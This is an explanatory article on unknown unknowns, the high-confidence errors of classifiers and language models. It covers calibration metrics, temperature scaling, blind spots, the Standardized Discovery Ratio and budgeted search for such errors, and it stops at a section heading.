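# Unknown unknowns in classifiers and their reduction with targeted synthetic data

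## Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is a prediction that a classifier makes with high confidence and gets wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as spam or not spam. Most classifiers also output a probability for the category they pick, and organisations use that number to decide which predictions a person should check. Unknown unknowns get past this check because their probabilities are high. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have developed ways to find these errors and repair the classifier with further training. Lippmann's dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Synthetic Data for Robust Language Modeling* (2026), describes one such repair, in which a language model generates an explanation of what an error has in common with others like it, then uses the explanation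 to write new training examples.

### From training data to a probability

Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. An optimisation procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs match the labels in the training set as closely as possible. Developers use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings. They leave the test set untouched until the end, and the classifier's accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, into 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

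The training, validation and test sets usually come from one pool, so a test score measures performance on data similar to the training data. Inputs after deployment may differ from that pool because time has passed, the users live somewhere else, or the task has changed slightly. This difference is called distribution shift.

A neural network that classifies produces one raw score, or logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

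$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network for cats, dogs and rabbits gives a photograph the logits 4, 1 and 0. Softmax takes their exponentials, 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and divides each by the total, 58.3, which gives probabilities of 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for rabbit. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability of the predicted label, is 0.936. Softmax only compares the scores with one another. A photograph of a lorry would also get three probabilities that add up to one, and one of them could be 0.936.

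Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$ over the training examples, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Even after the network classifies an example correctly, that example's loss keeps falling as $p$ rises, from 0.105 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.010 at $p = 0.99$. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, the remaining way to lower the loss is to raise its confidence.

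### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are right at that confidence. Out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0, 1].$$

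A finite test set has too few predictions at any exact value of $p$ to check this directly. The usual approximation sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is their mean confidence. For example, 100 predictions might fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 51 are right, for an accuracy of 0.85. The second has 40 with a mean confidence of 0.70, and 28 are right, for an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$. Because ECE uses the absolute value, it does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration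 in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy.

Good calibration does not rule out confident errors. A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 4% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.96, and calibration doesn't restrict which ones. For example, a classifier might assign a confidence of 0.96 to every picture in a bin of 1,000, 40 of which show white dogs. If it gets every white dog wrong and every other picture right, its accuracy still matches its confidence, so the bin adds nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE).

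The simplest correction for bad calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on the validation set, without changing the weights. At $T = 2$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 from the example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.936 to 0.736. The ranking of the categories stays the same, so temperature scaling can lower the confidence of an error but cannot change the predicted label. It works surprisingly well against average overconfidence. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, from 16.53% to 1.26%. The improvement was smaller on a set of news articles in 20 categories, where the ECE fell from 8.02% to 4.11%.

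### What a review threshold lets through

Suppose a company runs a classifier over 10,000 user comments a day, with a confidence threshold $\tau$ of 0.9. The classifier labels 7,000 comments with confidence of at least $\tau$, and the company acts on those labels without anyone reading the comments. The other 3,000 go to moderators.

Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of the comments below the threshold and on 94% of those above it. If the moderators make no mistakes, they correct 900 errors, and the remaining 420 take effect. Review has caught about two thirds of all errors but none of the confident ones, because moderators see only the comments below the threshold. If the company had trusted the mean confidence of 0.97 on the accepted comments, it would have expected 210 errors there, half the actual number. Raising $\tau$ to 0.97 would send errors between 0.90 and 0.97 to review, but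 an error at 0.99 would still pass, and the moderators would have to read many more comments, most of them already labelled correctly.

Systems in which people and classifiers share work often use the same arrangement. Guo and colleagues describe a hospital where doctors take over when a diagnosis network has low confidence. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) describes language models that hand uncertain cases to an expert or a checking tool. Neither system hands over a wrong diagnosis or label when the model is confident in it.

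Lippmann's main example of the danger is IBM's Watson for Oncology. Internal evaluations in 2018 found unsafe treatment recommendations, including a drug that could cause severe bleeding for a patient already at risk of haemorrhage. The example fits only loosely, because it concerns advice that seemed authoritative, and Lippmann reports no probability that could have been compared with a threshold.

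### Gaps and shortcuts in the training data

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. The classifier labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Dong, Zhang and Demartini, in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, reuse the example with different colours. In their version, white dogs dominate the training set and the classifier fails on black ones. They also created such a gap on purpose, using a set-up from Lakkaraju and colleagues. They removed every black cat from the training images in a collection of 25,000 cat and dog photographs, so that they could look for confident errors with a known cause.

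The loss depends only on the probabilities the network assigns to the training examples, so it does not penalize high confidence on a kind of animal that was absent from training. If the training set had no white dogs, the network's output for a white dog is a by-product of fitting other pictures.

A group missing from the training data does harm only when the classifier relies on a feature that fails for that group. In the example of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the classifier had access to nose shape, whiskers and eye shape as well as colour. A classifier that relied on whiskers would have classified the white dog correctly. However, colour separates the two classes perfectly in the training data, so a classifier that uses only colour makes no training errors, and nothing in training favours another feature. The loss then falls further as the weight on colour grows, so a white dog gets about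 the same large "cat" score as a white cat.

Text classifiers can fail in the same way. If every training review that mentions a certain actor happens to be positive, a sentiment classifier can learn to treat the actor's name as a sign of praise, and will then confidently label a negative review of his next film as positive. A validation set from the same pool does not expose the shortcut, since the shortcut works there too. Temperature scaling does not help much either, because developers choose $T$ using examples that include none of these errors.

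### Inputs far from the training data

One large family of networks is mathematically guaranteed to give high-confidence predictions on inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose layers apply the function $\max(0, t)$, known as ReLU, or a close variant. Because ReLU consists of two linear pieces, a network that combines it with linear layers divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

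Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so from some $\alpha$ onwards the scaled input stays in one of them for good. In that region the logit of category $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The category with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$, call it $w$, pulls ahead of every other category $j$ by a margin $m_j$ that grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of the winner's logit gives its confidence in terms of these margins:

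$$p_w = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq w} e^{-m_j}}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, each term of the sum shrinks towards zero, so the confidence approaches 1. With two categories and a margin of $\alpha$, the confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 3$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$. The result holds for almost every starting point $x$, provided that no two categories share the same $v_k$ in a region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, because the margin becomes $\alpha / T$, which still grows without limit. Rejecting inputs with low confidence fails too, because these inputs receive high confidence.

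It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can scale an image indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also does not cover the language models now used as text classifiers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. A network for CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test images. Its mean confidence was still 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories, and 0.825 on blurred random noise. When the researchers adjusted the noise to raise the confidence, it reached 1.000. Means of about 0.8 would fall below a threshold of 0.9, though an average gives little indication of how many individual images lie above it.

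The same researchers also trained networks to give near-uniform probabilities on noise, including noise adjusted to raise the network's confidence. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on adjusted noise to 0.112, and its test error went from 8.87% to 8.44%. But its mean confidence was still 0.764 on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photograph but other objects. The training therefore helps with inputs that look like nothing in the training set but does little for familiar-looking ones, such as the white dog. A change of architecture can remove the problem of high confidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an extra category can be added that outweighs the original ones there.

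### Wrong training labels

If annotators have marked sarcastic reviews as positive, a classifier that reproduces their labels will be wrong about sarcasm, and the better it fits those labels, the more confident it will be. The loss is calculated the same way whether a label is right or wrong. A network large enough to fit its whole training set can also fit the wrong labels, and further training then pushes up its confidence in those too. This last step is an inference from Guo and colleagues' observations of confidence during training; they did not vary the number of wrong labels.

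Scattered labelling mistakes in the training data probably do less damage than consistent ones, because correctly labelled examples nearby counteract them, whereas a classifier can learn a consistent mistake as a rule. If a label in the test set is wrong, a correct and confident prediction counts as a confident error, and a search for such errors will find it.

### Overconfidence in older and current models

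In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-category tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of 1990s design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, compared with 16.53% for a 110-layer network. Calibration tended to be worse in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalisation (a rescaling of values between layers), or had a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on the same test images got worse, so the network became more accurate while its confidence became a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

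That finding is still widely quoted, but it is out of date for image classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that accuracy and calibration had improved together in newer designs. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that recent networks were underconfident on familiar data. One of these, ConvNeXt, correctly classified 86.2% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, but its confidence was too low, which gave it an ECE of 9.4%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6%.

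Underconfidence is good for a review pipeline up to a point, but Hekler and colleagues also found that distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in every design they tried, by a little in the newer networks and a lot in the older ones. In some cases, recalibration made calibration worse. On heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling left EVA, another recent network, with an ECE 3.4 percentage points higher than no correction. The favourable pattern also did not hold for medical images. When the team corrupted images of skin lesions, calibration got worse along with accuracy in all the designs, including the recent ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports similar results for models of satellite images. Temperature scaling with a temperature chosen on clear images raised one model's ECE under heavy cloud from 40.0% to 40.3%.

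There are two ways to get a confidence from a language model, and they can give different results. When the model picks from a fixed list of labels, the softmax probability of the label serves as the confidence, just as in an ordinary classifier, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains. Alternatively, the user can ask the model to state a percentage.

Dhar and colleagues used softmax probability as the measure of confidence to test models that classify from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Over eight tasks, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 12.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18.3% for the much smaller Phi-4-mini. These figures fell to 4.5% and 6.1% when a separate small network used the prompt examples to predict whether the answer would be right.

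In a preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, eleven models from 2024 and 2025 stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. Most of the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, and overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%. Confidence fell as questions got harder, but much more slowly than accuracy. A review pipeline that relies on stated confidence will therefore send people easy cases that don't need review, and that confidence is least reliable on the hard cases where people are needed.

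Newer models have not solved this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable, and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The test is small, was run by one independent researcher, and uses questions chosen to be tricky, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores.

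Part of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that this training harms calibration in six open-weight models, and that the chat format worsens it further. The models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answer than to the same answer from the user.

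Slightly rewording an input can reveal a confident error if the answer changes, but some errors may survive this test. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) examined the internal states of three open-weight models and found that overconfident errors were not noticeably more sensitive to small changes than confident correct answers.

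## What counts as an unknown unknown, and as a blind spot

Researchers use "unknown unknown" to mean either a prediction that is confident and wrong or a failure that nobody foresaw. The two often coincide, which is probably why few papers separate them. The difference matters when counting unknown unknowns, because a confident error that a team has already found in its own validation set meets only the first definition.

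### From "we don't know" to a threshold

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US secretary of defence, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002. *Beat the Machine* (2011), by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, applied it to predictive models, and later authors usually cite the 2015 journal version. Their example is a firm that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Errors on pages where the model is uncertain are known unknowns, since the firm can use the low scores to find them. The unknown unknowns are the pages on which the model is confident and wrong. The paper sets no threshold for "confident" and treats severity as a matter of degree. The researchers paid people to find errors, and the payment rose with the model's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents.

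Much of the meaning of "unknown" also comes from the setting the paper describes, where running the system does not reveal the true answers. A firm that passes a hateful page as harmless usually never finds out. A card company's classifier can be just as confident when it misses a fraud, but the company soon hears about it from the customer. The important cases are also rare. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages, so if a classifier gets 95% of each class right, a person checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it passed.

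Lakkaraju and colleagues kept the confidence criterion but dropped most of the setting. They define a known unknown as an error made with low confidence and an unknown unknown as one made with high confidence, with the threshold chosen by the system's designer. They look at one label at a time, the "critical class", for which false positives have serious consequences. If the firm in the example chose "harmless" as its critical class, it would look for hate speech that the classifier had missed. If it chose "hateful", it would look for innocent pages that the classifier had blocked. They also restrict themselves to errors caused by systematic biases in the training data, although their definition includes no test for the cause. Bansal and Weld (2018) use the same core definition in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, where an unknown unknown is an input on which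 a classifier makes a high-confidence mistake.

The most explicit version is in Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*. Let $x$ be a text with true label $y$, and let the classifier predict the label $y_p$ with confidence $c$. The text is an unknown unknown if

$$y_p \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad c \geq \tau .$$

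If a program has perturbed the text, that is, made a small change such as swapping in a synonym, the perturbed text $\bar{x}$ must also keep the true label $y$. In their example, a program changes "I'm honestly so sad" to "I'm honestly so dejected", and a sentiment classifier labels the result positive with a confidence of 0.94. The true label is still negative, so all the conditions hold.

Without the condition on perturbed texts, a classifier's correct answers could be counted as errors. If a program changed "a good film" to "a bad film" and the classifier switched from positive to negative, comparing its answer with the old label would show a confident mistake. Lippmann and colleagues checked 100 perturbed texts by hand and found none whose true label had changed, though this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. One of their examples may also violate the condition.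 A crowdworker noticed that a perturbation had turned the date "June 15" into "John 15", which reads as a Bible reference. If it comes from their task of judging whether two sentences mean the same, a sentence about John 15 arguably no longer matches one about June 15, and the classifier would have been right to change its answer.

### Confident errors and unforeseen errors

Lippmann's dissertation uses "unknown unknowns" in both senses. In the opening pages, Lippmann uses the term for all high-confidence errors, but a few pages later narrows it to those that "fall outside anticipated evaluation coverage" and that did not surface during training or validation. The narrower sense is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the dissertation's experiments fit only the broader one, because the method starts from unknown unknowns found in the validation set.

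Errors that fit only one of these ideas are easy to find. The researchers mentioned earlier who removed every black cat from a set of training photographs knew in advance what their classifier would get wrong. When it labels a black cat as a dog with a confidence of 0.97, the error is confident but expected. An error can also be unexpected but not confident. Suppose a classifier trained on English film reviews receives one in Dutch, which nobody on the team had thought of. It wrongly labels the review positive with a confidence of 0.55, which is low enough for the confidence check to send the review to a moderator.

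Whether an error was foreseen depends on the people involved. Two teams could run the same classifier on the same inputs, and only one of them might have thought about sarcasm. To count unforeseen errors, a team would have to write down its expectations before testing, and almost nobody does. The broader definition is the workable one because anyone with the labels and confidences can reproduce the count. It includes every wrong prediction with confidence at or above $\tau$, whether or not anyone foresaw it. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022), a study of models that predict which students will fail an online course, counts unknown unknowns even in the training set, where every answer was available from the start.

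### Hard cases

An error that a team has found but not repaired still meets the broader definition, because the classifier will keep making it with the same confidence. The error stops counting if the predicted label becomes correct, or if the confidence falls below $\tau$ while the label stays wrong. Temperature scaling alone can lower the confidence enough. With a temperature of 5, the confidence in the "dejected" example drops from 0.94 to 0.63. If $\tau$ is 0.65, the classifier now has one fewer unknown unknown, but it still labels a miserable text as happy. The change is an improvement only if someone reviews the predictions below the threshold.

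Ambiguous inputs are harder to settle. Attenberg and colleagues assume that "the truth would not be in dispute if known", which is a strong assumption for hate speech. Suppose three out of five annotators call a page hateful and two call it harmless. Under the majority label, a prediction of "harmless" at 0.9 confidence is an unknown unknown, while a prediction of "hateful" at 0.9 is a success. Since people split 60 to 40, a confidence of 0.9 looks too high in both cases. The problem is mainly the confidence, and adding the page to the training data with the majority label would push the classifier towards certainty about a page on which people disagree.

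One solution is to count only inputs on which people agree. Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes CATS4ML, a public challenge to find examples that humans can interpret reliably but on which many models would confidently disagree. Requiring human agreement makes the errors much more convincing, but it takes several labels per input and excludes contested cases, which for hate speech may be the ones people care about most.

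A wrong reference label can make a correct, confident prediction look like an unknown unknown, and these false cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as classifiers improve. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 confident predictions in a two-class task and gets 970 right, while 2% of the reference labels are wrong, scattered at random. About 19 correct predictions will look like errors, and about one real error will look correct. That leaves about 49 apparent errors, roughly 40% of which are labelling mistakes. If the classifier had got 990 right, there would be about 30 apparent errors, two thirds of them labelling mistakes. Anyone who plans to study these errors and write training data from them should check the labels first.

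Lippmann and colleagues count adversarial inputs, which an attacker or a program has changed to cause a mistake, as unknown unknowns as long as the true label stays the same. Google excludes manipulated images from its challenge, reasoning that real-world examples better show how a model fails in daily use. Lippmann's dissertation takes a somewhat awkward position between the two. Lippmann excludes adversarial robustness "in the strict security sense" and states an interest in naturally occurring changes to inputs, yet many of the errors come from two attack programs, TextFooler, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

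There is a case for doing this. A person could easily have written "dejected", so the error would sooner or later have turned up without the attack. The case is weaker for altered characters, because people make typing mistakes by accident, while an attack program chooses its changes for their effect on the classifier. The number of confident errors after an attack is therefore a poor estimate of the number in ordinary use.

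Some inputs belong to classes that were missing from the classifier's training data. Open-set recognition is the branch of machine learning that tries to build classifiers able to reject such inputs, and researchers in that field often use "unknown unknown" for the missing classes themselves. In this sense, a photograph of a lorry is an unknown unknown for a classifier trained only on cats, dogs and rabbits, whatever the classifier's confidence. The photograph is also a confident error if the classifier labels it "cat" with confidence 0.94, but not if the confidence is 0.40. The white dog that a classifier takes for a cat is a confident error but not an unknown unknown in this sense, because the training data included dogs.

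The two senses call for different fixes. Labelling the white dog correctly and retraining may help, because "dog" is one of the classifier's categories. The classifier cannot handle the lorry correctly until the developers add a category for it or allow the classifier to decline to answer.

*Exploratory machine learning with unknown unknowns* uses the term for another problem, in which the training data already contain an unrecognised class under other labels because the recorded features are too poor to tell it apart. For example, doctors may not yet have distinguished a disease from a similar one. The classifier's predictions can then match every label in the test set, in which case a search for confident errors finds nothing.

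### Is 0.65 confident?

Lippmann and colleagues follow Lakkaraju and colleagues in setting $\tau$ to 0.65 for tasks with two classes. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the general practice. The threshold is low for two classes, because the probabilities add up to one and the classifier picks the larger, so its confidence cannot fall below 0.5 and 70% of the possible range lies above the threshold. At a confidence of exactly 0.65, the classifier will be wrong 35% of the time if it is well calibrated. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1, so the same threshold is much more demanding.

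The choice has a large effect on the count. Take an invented two-class classifier that is perfectly calibrated and makes 1,000 predictions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 45 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 30 |
| 0.98 | 300 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 151 |

Of the 151 errors, 106 are unknown unknowns at $\tau = 0.65$, 36 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 6 at $\tau = 0.95$. At the lowest threshold, "unknown unknown" means little more than "error", and a method that reduces the count may have worked mostly on cases that many organisations would have sent to a person anyway. The natural choice for $\tau$ is the confidence at which an organisation stops checking in practice. Where that varies, reporting the count at several thresholds would help.

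Two classifiers with about the same accuracy can also have different numbers of unknown unknowns. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, had fewer than a BiLSTM, a type of neural network, at comparable accuracy. This was mainly because the random forests made more of their errors with low confidence, so an instructor would have had more students to check by hand. In one large online course, an unknown-unknown rate of 2% meant more than 300 students.

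### Errors that a calibrated classifier has to make

The classifier in the table is calibrated, yet it has 106 unknown unknowns at the usual threshold. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) use this point to criticize how researchers had measured success. A calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the predictions it makes with 0.9 confidence. Someone who labels 100 of these predictions and finds ten errors has found only as many as the confidence implied, and would probably have found about as many by choosing at random. A method that gets credit for every error above a threshold may therefore get credit for errors that random selection would also have found.

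Their answer is to divide the number of errors found by the number to expect. Suppose someone sends $B$ predictions, each with a confidence above 0.65, to an oracle, meaning whoever supplies the true labels. For prediction number $i$, let $c_i$ be the confidence, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The Standardized Discovery Ratio is

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_B}{(1 - c_1) + (1 - c_2) + \dots + (1 - c_B)}$$

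The ratio's numerator counts the errors, and its denominator adds up the error probabilities implied by the confidences. A ratio of one means errors turned up at the expected rate. The later paper by Bennette and colleagues credits the measure to Maurer and Bennette (2019).

Suppose one search labels 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.70 and finds 30 errors, and another labels 100 at 0.95 and finds 15. Those confidences imply 30 errors in the first search and five in the second, so the ratios of found to expected errors are 1 and 3. The first search found more errors, but only the second found more than the classifier's confidence already implied.

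The ratio can be noisy at high confidence, where few errors are expected. In a random sample of 100 predictions made at 0.99 confidence by a calibrated classifier, the expected number of errors is one, but there is about an 8% chance of finding three or more, which gives a ratio of at least 3. The highest possible ratio also depends on the confidence. If every labelled prediction is wrong, the ratio is 10 at a confidence of 0.9 but less than 3 at 0.66. The ratios of two searches are therefore comparable only if the searches covered predictions with similar confidence.

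Bennette and colleagues also prove a link between the ratio and overconfidence. Suppose a classifier is never overconfident, so that at every confidence level the share of correct predictions is at least as high as the confidence. In a large random sample, the expected number of errors then cannot exceed the denominator, and the expected ratio is at most one. An expected ratio above one therefore means the classifier is overconfident at some level. The proof assumes random sampling, but a search does not select predictions at random, so they treat a high ratio from a search as a hint of overconfidence and not as proof. To reduce the risk of only rediscovering poor calibration, they applied temperature scaling to all their classifiers before searching.

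The objection is right about how to judge a search, but it is a less convincing reason to stop calling the expected errors unknown unknowns. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient just as much when a statistician had allowed for it. The ratio changes the unit of study from single errors to sets of predictions, because a single error at 0.9 confidence is unsurprising and so cannot show a weakness beyond the stated uncertainty.

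### Blind spots

A blind spot is a group of similar inputs on which a classifier is often confident and wrong. Bennette and colleagues use the term for individual high-confidence errors, while Lippmann uses it for clusters of them. The cluster definition is more useful because a team that knows what the errors in a cluster have in common can look for more of them and write training examples of the same kind.

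Attenberg and colleagues tested whether confident errors cluster by training a second model on the collected errors to distinguish hateful pages that had passed as harmless from harmless pages that had been flagged. If the errors had been isolated oddities, the second model should have had little to learn from. They concluded that the errors seemed to form coherent areas that the original model had missed. Some of that coherence may come from the search itself, though, since people paid for each error have a good reason to submit variations on whatever worked last time.

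Lakkaraju and colleagues build on the same observation and make two assumptions. The first is that errors caused by biased training data are close together in feature space, where each measured property of an input is one dimension. The second is that the available features are informative enough to characterise the errors, even though the classifier failed to use them. White dogs form a compact group if the features include colour and nose shape, but sarcastic reviews may be scattered across the space if the only features are word counts. They point out that without informative features, no algorithm can do better than blind search. Whether a set of errors looks like a blind spot therefore depends partly on the features chosen to describe the inputs.

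The description also has to work without the true labels. A person can apply "reviews that begin by quoting the film's publicity" to a new review before knowing whether the classifier is right. Collecting all of a classifier's confident errors and describing them as "inputs that the classifier gets wrong" would not help anyone recognise the next one.

Lippmann and colleagues write that "a model with blind spots is a poorly calibrated model", but the earlier example of the white dogs counts against this. A more extreme case shows that a classifier can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong on most inputs of one kind. Suppose it labels 1,000 film reviews, all with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 900 right, but all 100 errors fall among 120 reviews that begin by quoting the film's publicity.

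| Reviews | Number | Errors | Accuracy | Expected errors | SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the publicity | 120 | 100 | 17% | 12 | 8.3 |
| All others | 880 | 0 | 100% | 88 | 0 |
| Together | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 100 | 1.0 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated overall, yet it is wrong five times out of six on an easily recognised kind of review. Its underconfidence on the other 880 reviews exactly offsets its overconfidence on these 120. Temperature scaling cannot separate the two groups, because it adjusts equal confidences by the same amount. The table also shows that a search cannot prove a classifier is overconfident overall, because someone who labelled only the 120 reviews would report a ratio of 8.3 even though this classifier is calibrated.

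The claim holds up better when the mix of inputs changes. If studios start printing bolder slogans and the share of reviews that quote them rises from 12% to 30%, the same classifier gets 750 out of 1,000 reviews right while its confidence stays at 0.9, so it is clearly poorly calibrated. A blind spot therefore makes calibration sensitive to changes in the mix of inputs, even where it does not make calibration poor. The converse of the claim also fails. A classifier that is right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.9, with its errors spread evenly over every kind of input, is badly calibrated but has no particular blind spot.

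The notion that does catch the 120 reviews is calibration within groups. It requires confidence to match accuracy inside each group $G$ from a chosen collection, as well as overall:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p,\ X \in G) = p$$

Multicalibration is a demanding version of this for large collections of overlapping groups. In a two-class task, it can require the classifier to change its answers, which ordinary calibration does not. Confidence in the predicted label cannot go below 0.5, so adjusting confidence alone cannot match an accuracy of 17%. If the classifier switched the label on all 120 reviews, it would get 100 of them right, and its overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 98%.

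Calibration within groups covers only the groups that somebody thought to include, so it can still miss unforeseen errors. Including every possible group doesn't work either, because one of them is exactly the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and only a classifier without errors could pass. Small groups are also noisy. In a group of ten predictions at a confidence of 0.9, a calibrated classifier makes three or more errors about 7% of the time. A team that checks 100 such groups should expect about seven to look like blind spots by chance, and would need to label new examples from each suspect group to find out which blind spots are real.

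## Searching for confident errors with a labelling budget

Labels cost money and take time, so a team can usually check only a small part of a classifier's predictions. In the search problem posed by Lakkaraju and colleagues, a hospital or a court has bought a classifier and can see its predictions and confidences, but not its weights or training data. It also has a pool of unlabelled inputs that the classifier assigned to the critical class with confidence above $\tau$. An oracle, here a doctor or a paid annotator, will label only $B$ of these inputs, and the task is to choose the $B$ that reveal the largest number of confident errors.

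Some labels cost more than others, since a long review takes longer to read than a short one. Query number $t$ therefore earns the utility

$$u_t = e_t - \gamma k_t$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 if it is right, $k_t$ is the cost of the true label on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how much cost matters. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the value in their experiments, an error in the longest review earns 0.8, and a correct prediction on the same review earns −0.2. The goal is the highest total over all $B$ queries. Nobody knows $e_t$ or $k_t$ until the oracle has answered.

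### Why uncertainty is the wrong guide

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to label while a classifier is still in training. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, selects the inputs the classifier is least certain about. This works well in training because labels for inputs near the boundary between two classes help locate that boundary. But confident errors usually lie well away from the boundary, on the wrong side, so a white dog classified as a cat with 0.97 confidence would be among the last images selected for labelling.

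Uncertainty sampling over all of a classifier's predictions would use the budget on cases below $\tau$, which go to a reviewer anyway. If it is restricted to the pool above $\tau$, it labels the predictions just above the threshold first and may miss the most confident errors. The calibrated classifier in the earlier table made 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.70, 30 of them wrong, and 300 at 0.98, six of them wrong. With $\tau$ at 0.65 and a budget of 100 labels, uncertainty sampling labels all the predictions at 0.70, so it finds 30 errors but misses all six at 0.98.

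Thirty errors is a good count, and in a later comparison by Bennette and colleagues, a low-confidence search was among the best methods by number of errors found. But those 30 were already expected from the classifier's confidence, and a company that reviews everything below 0.9 would have caught them. Finding the others requires a signal besides confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the oracle's earlier answers, assuming that an input similar to a known error is more likely to be an error too.

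### Dividing the pool into describable groups

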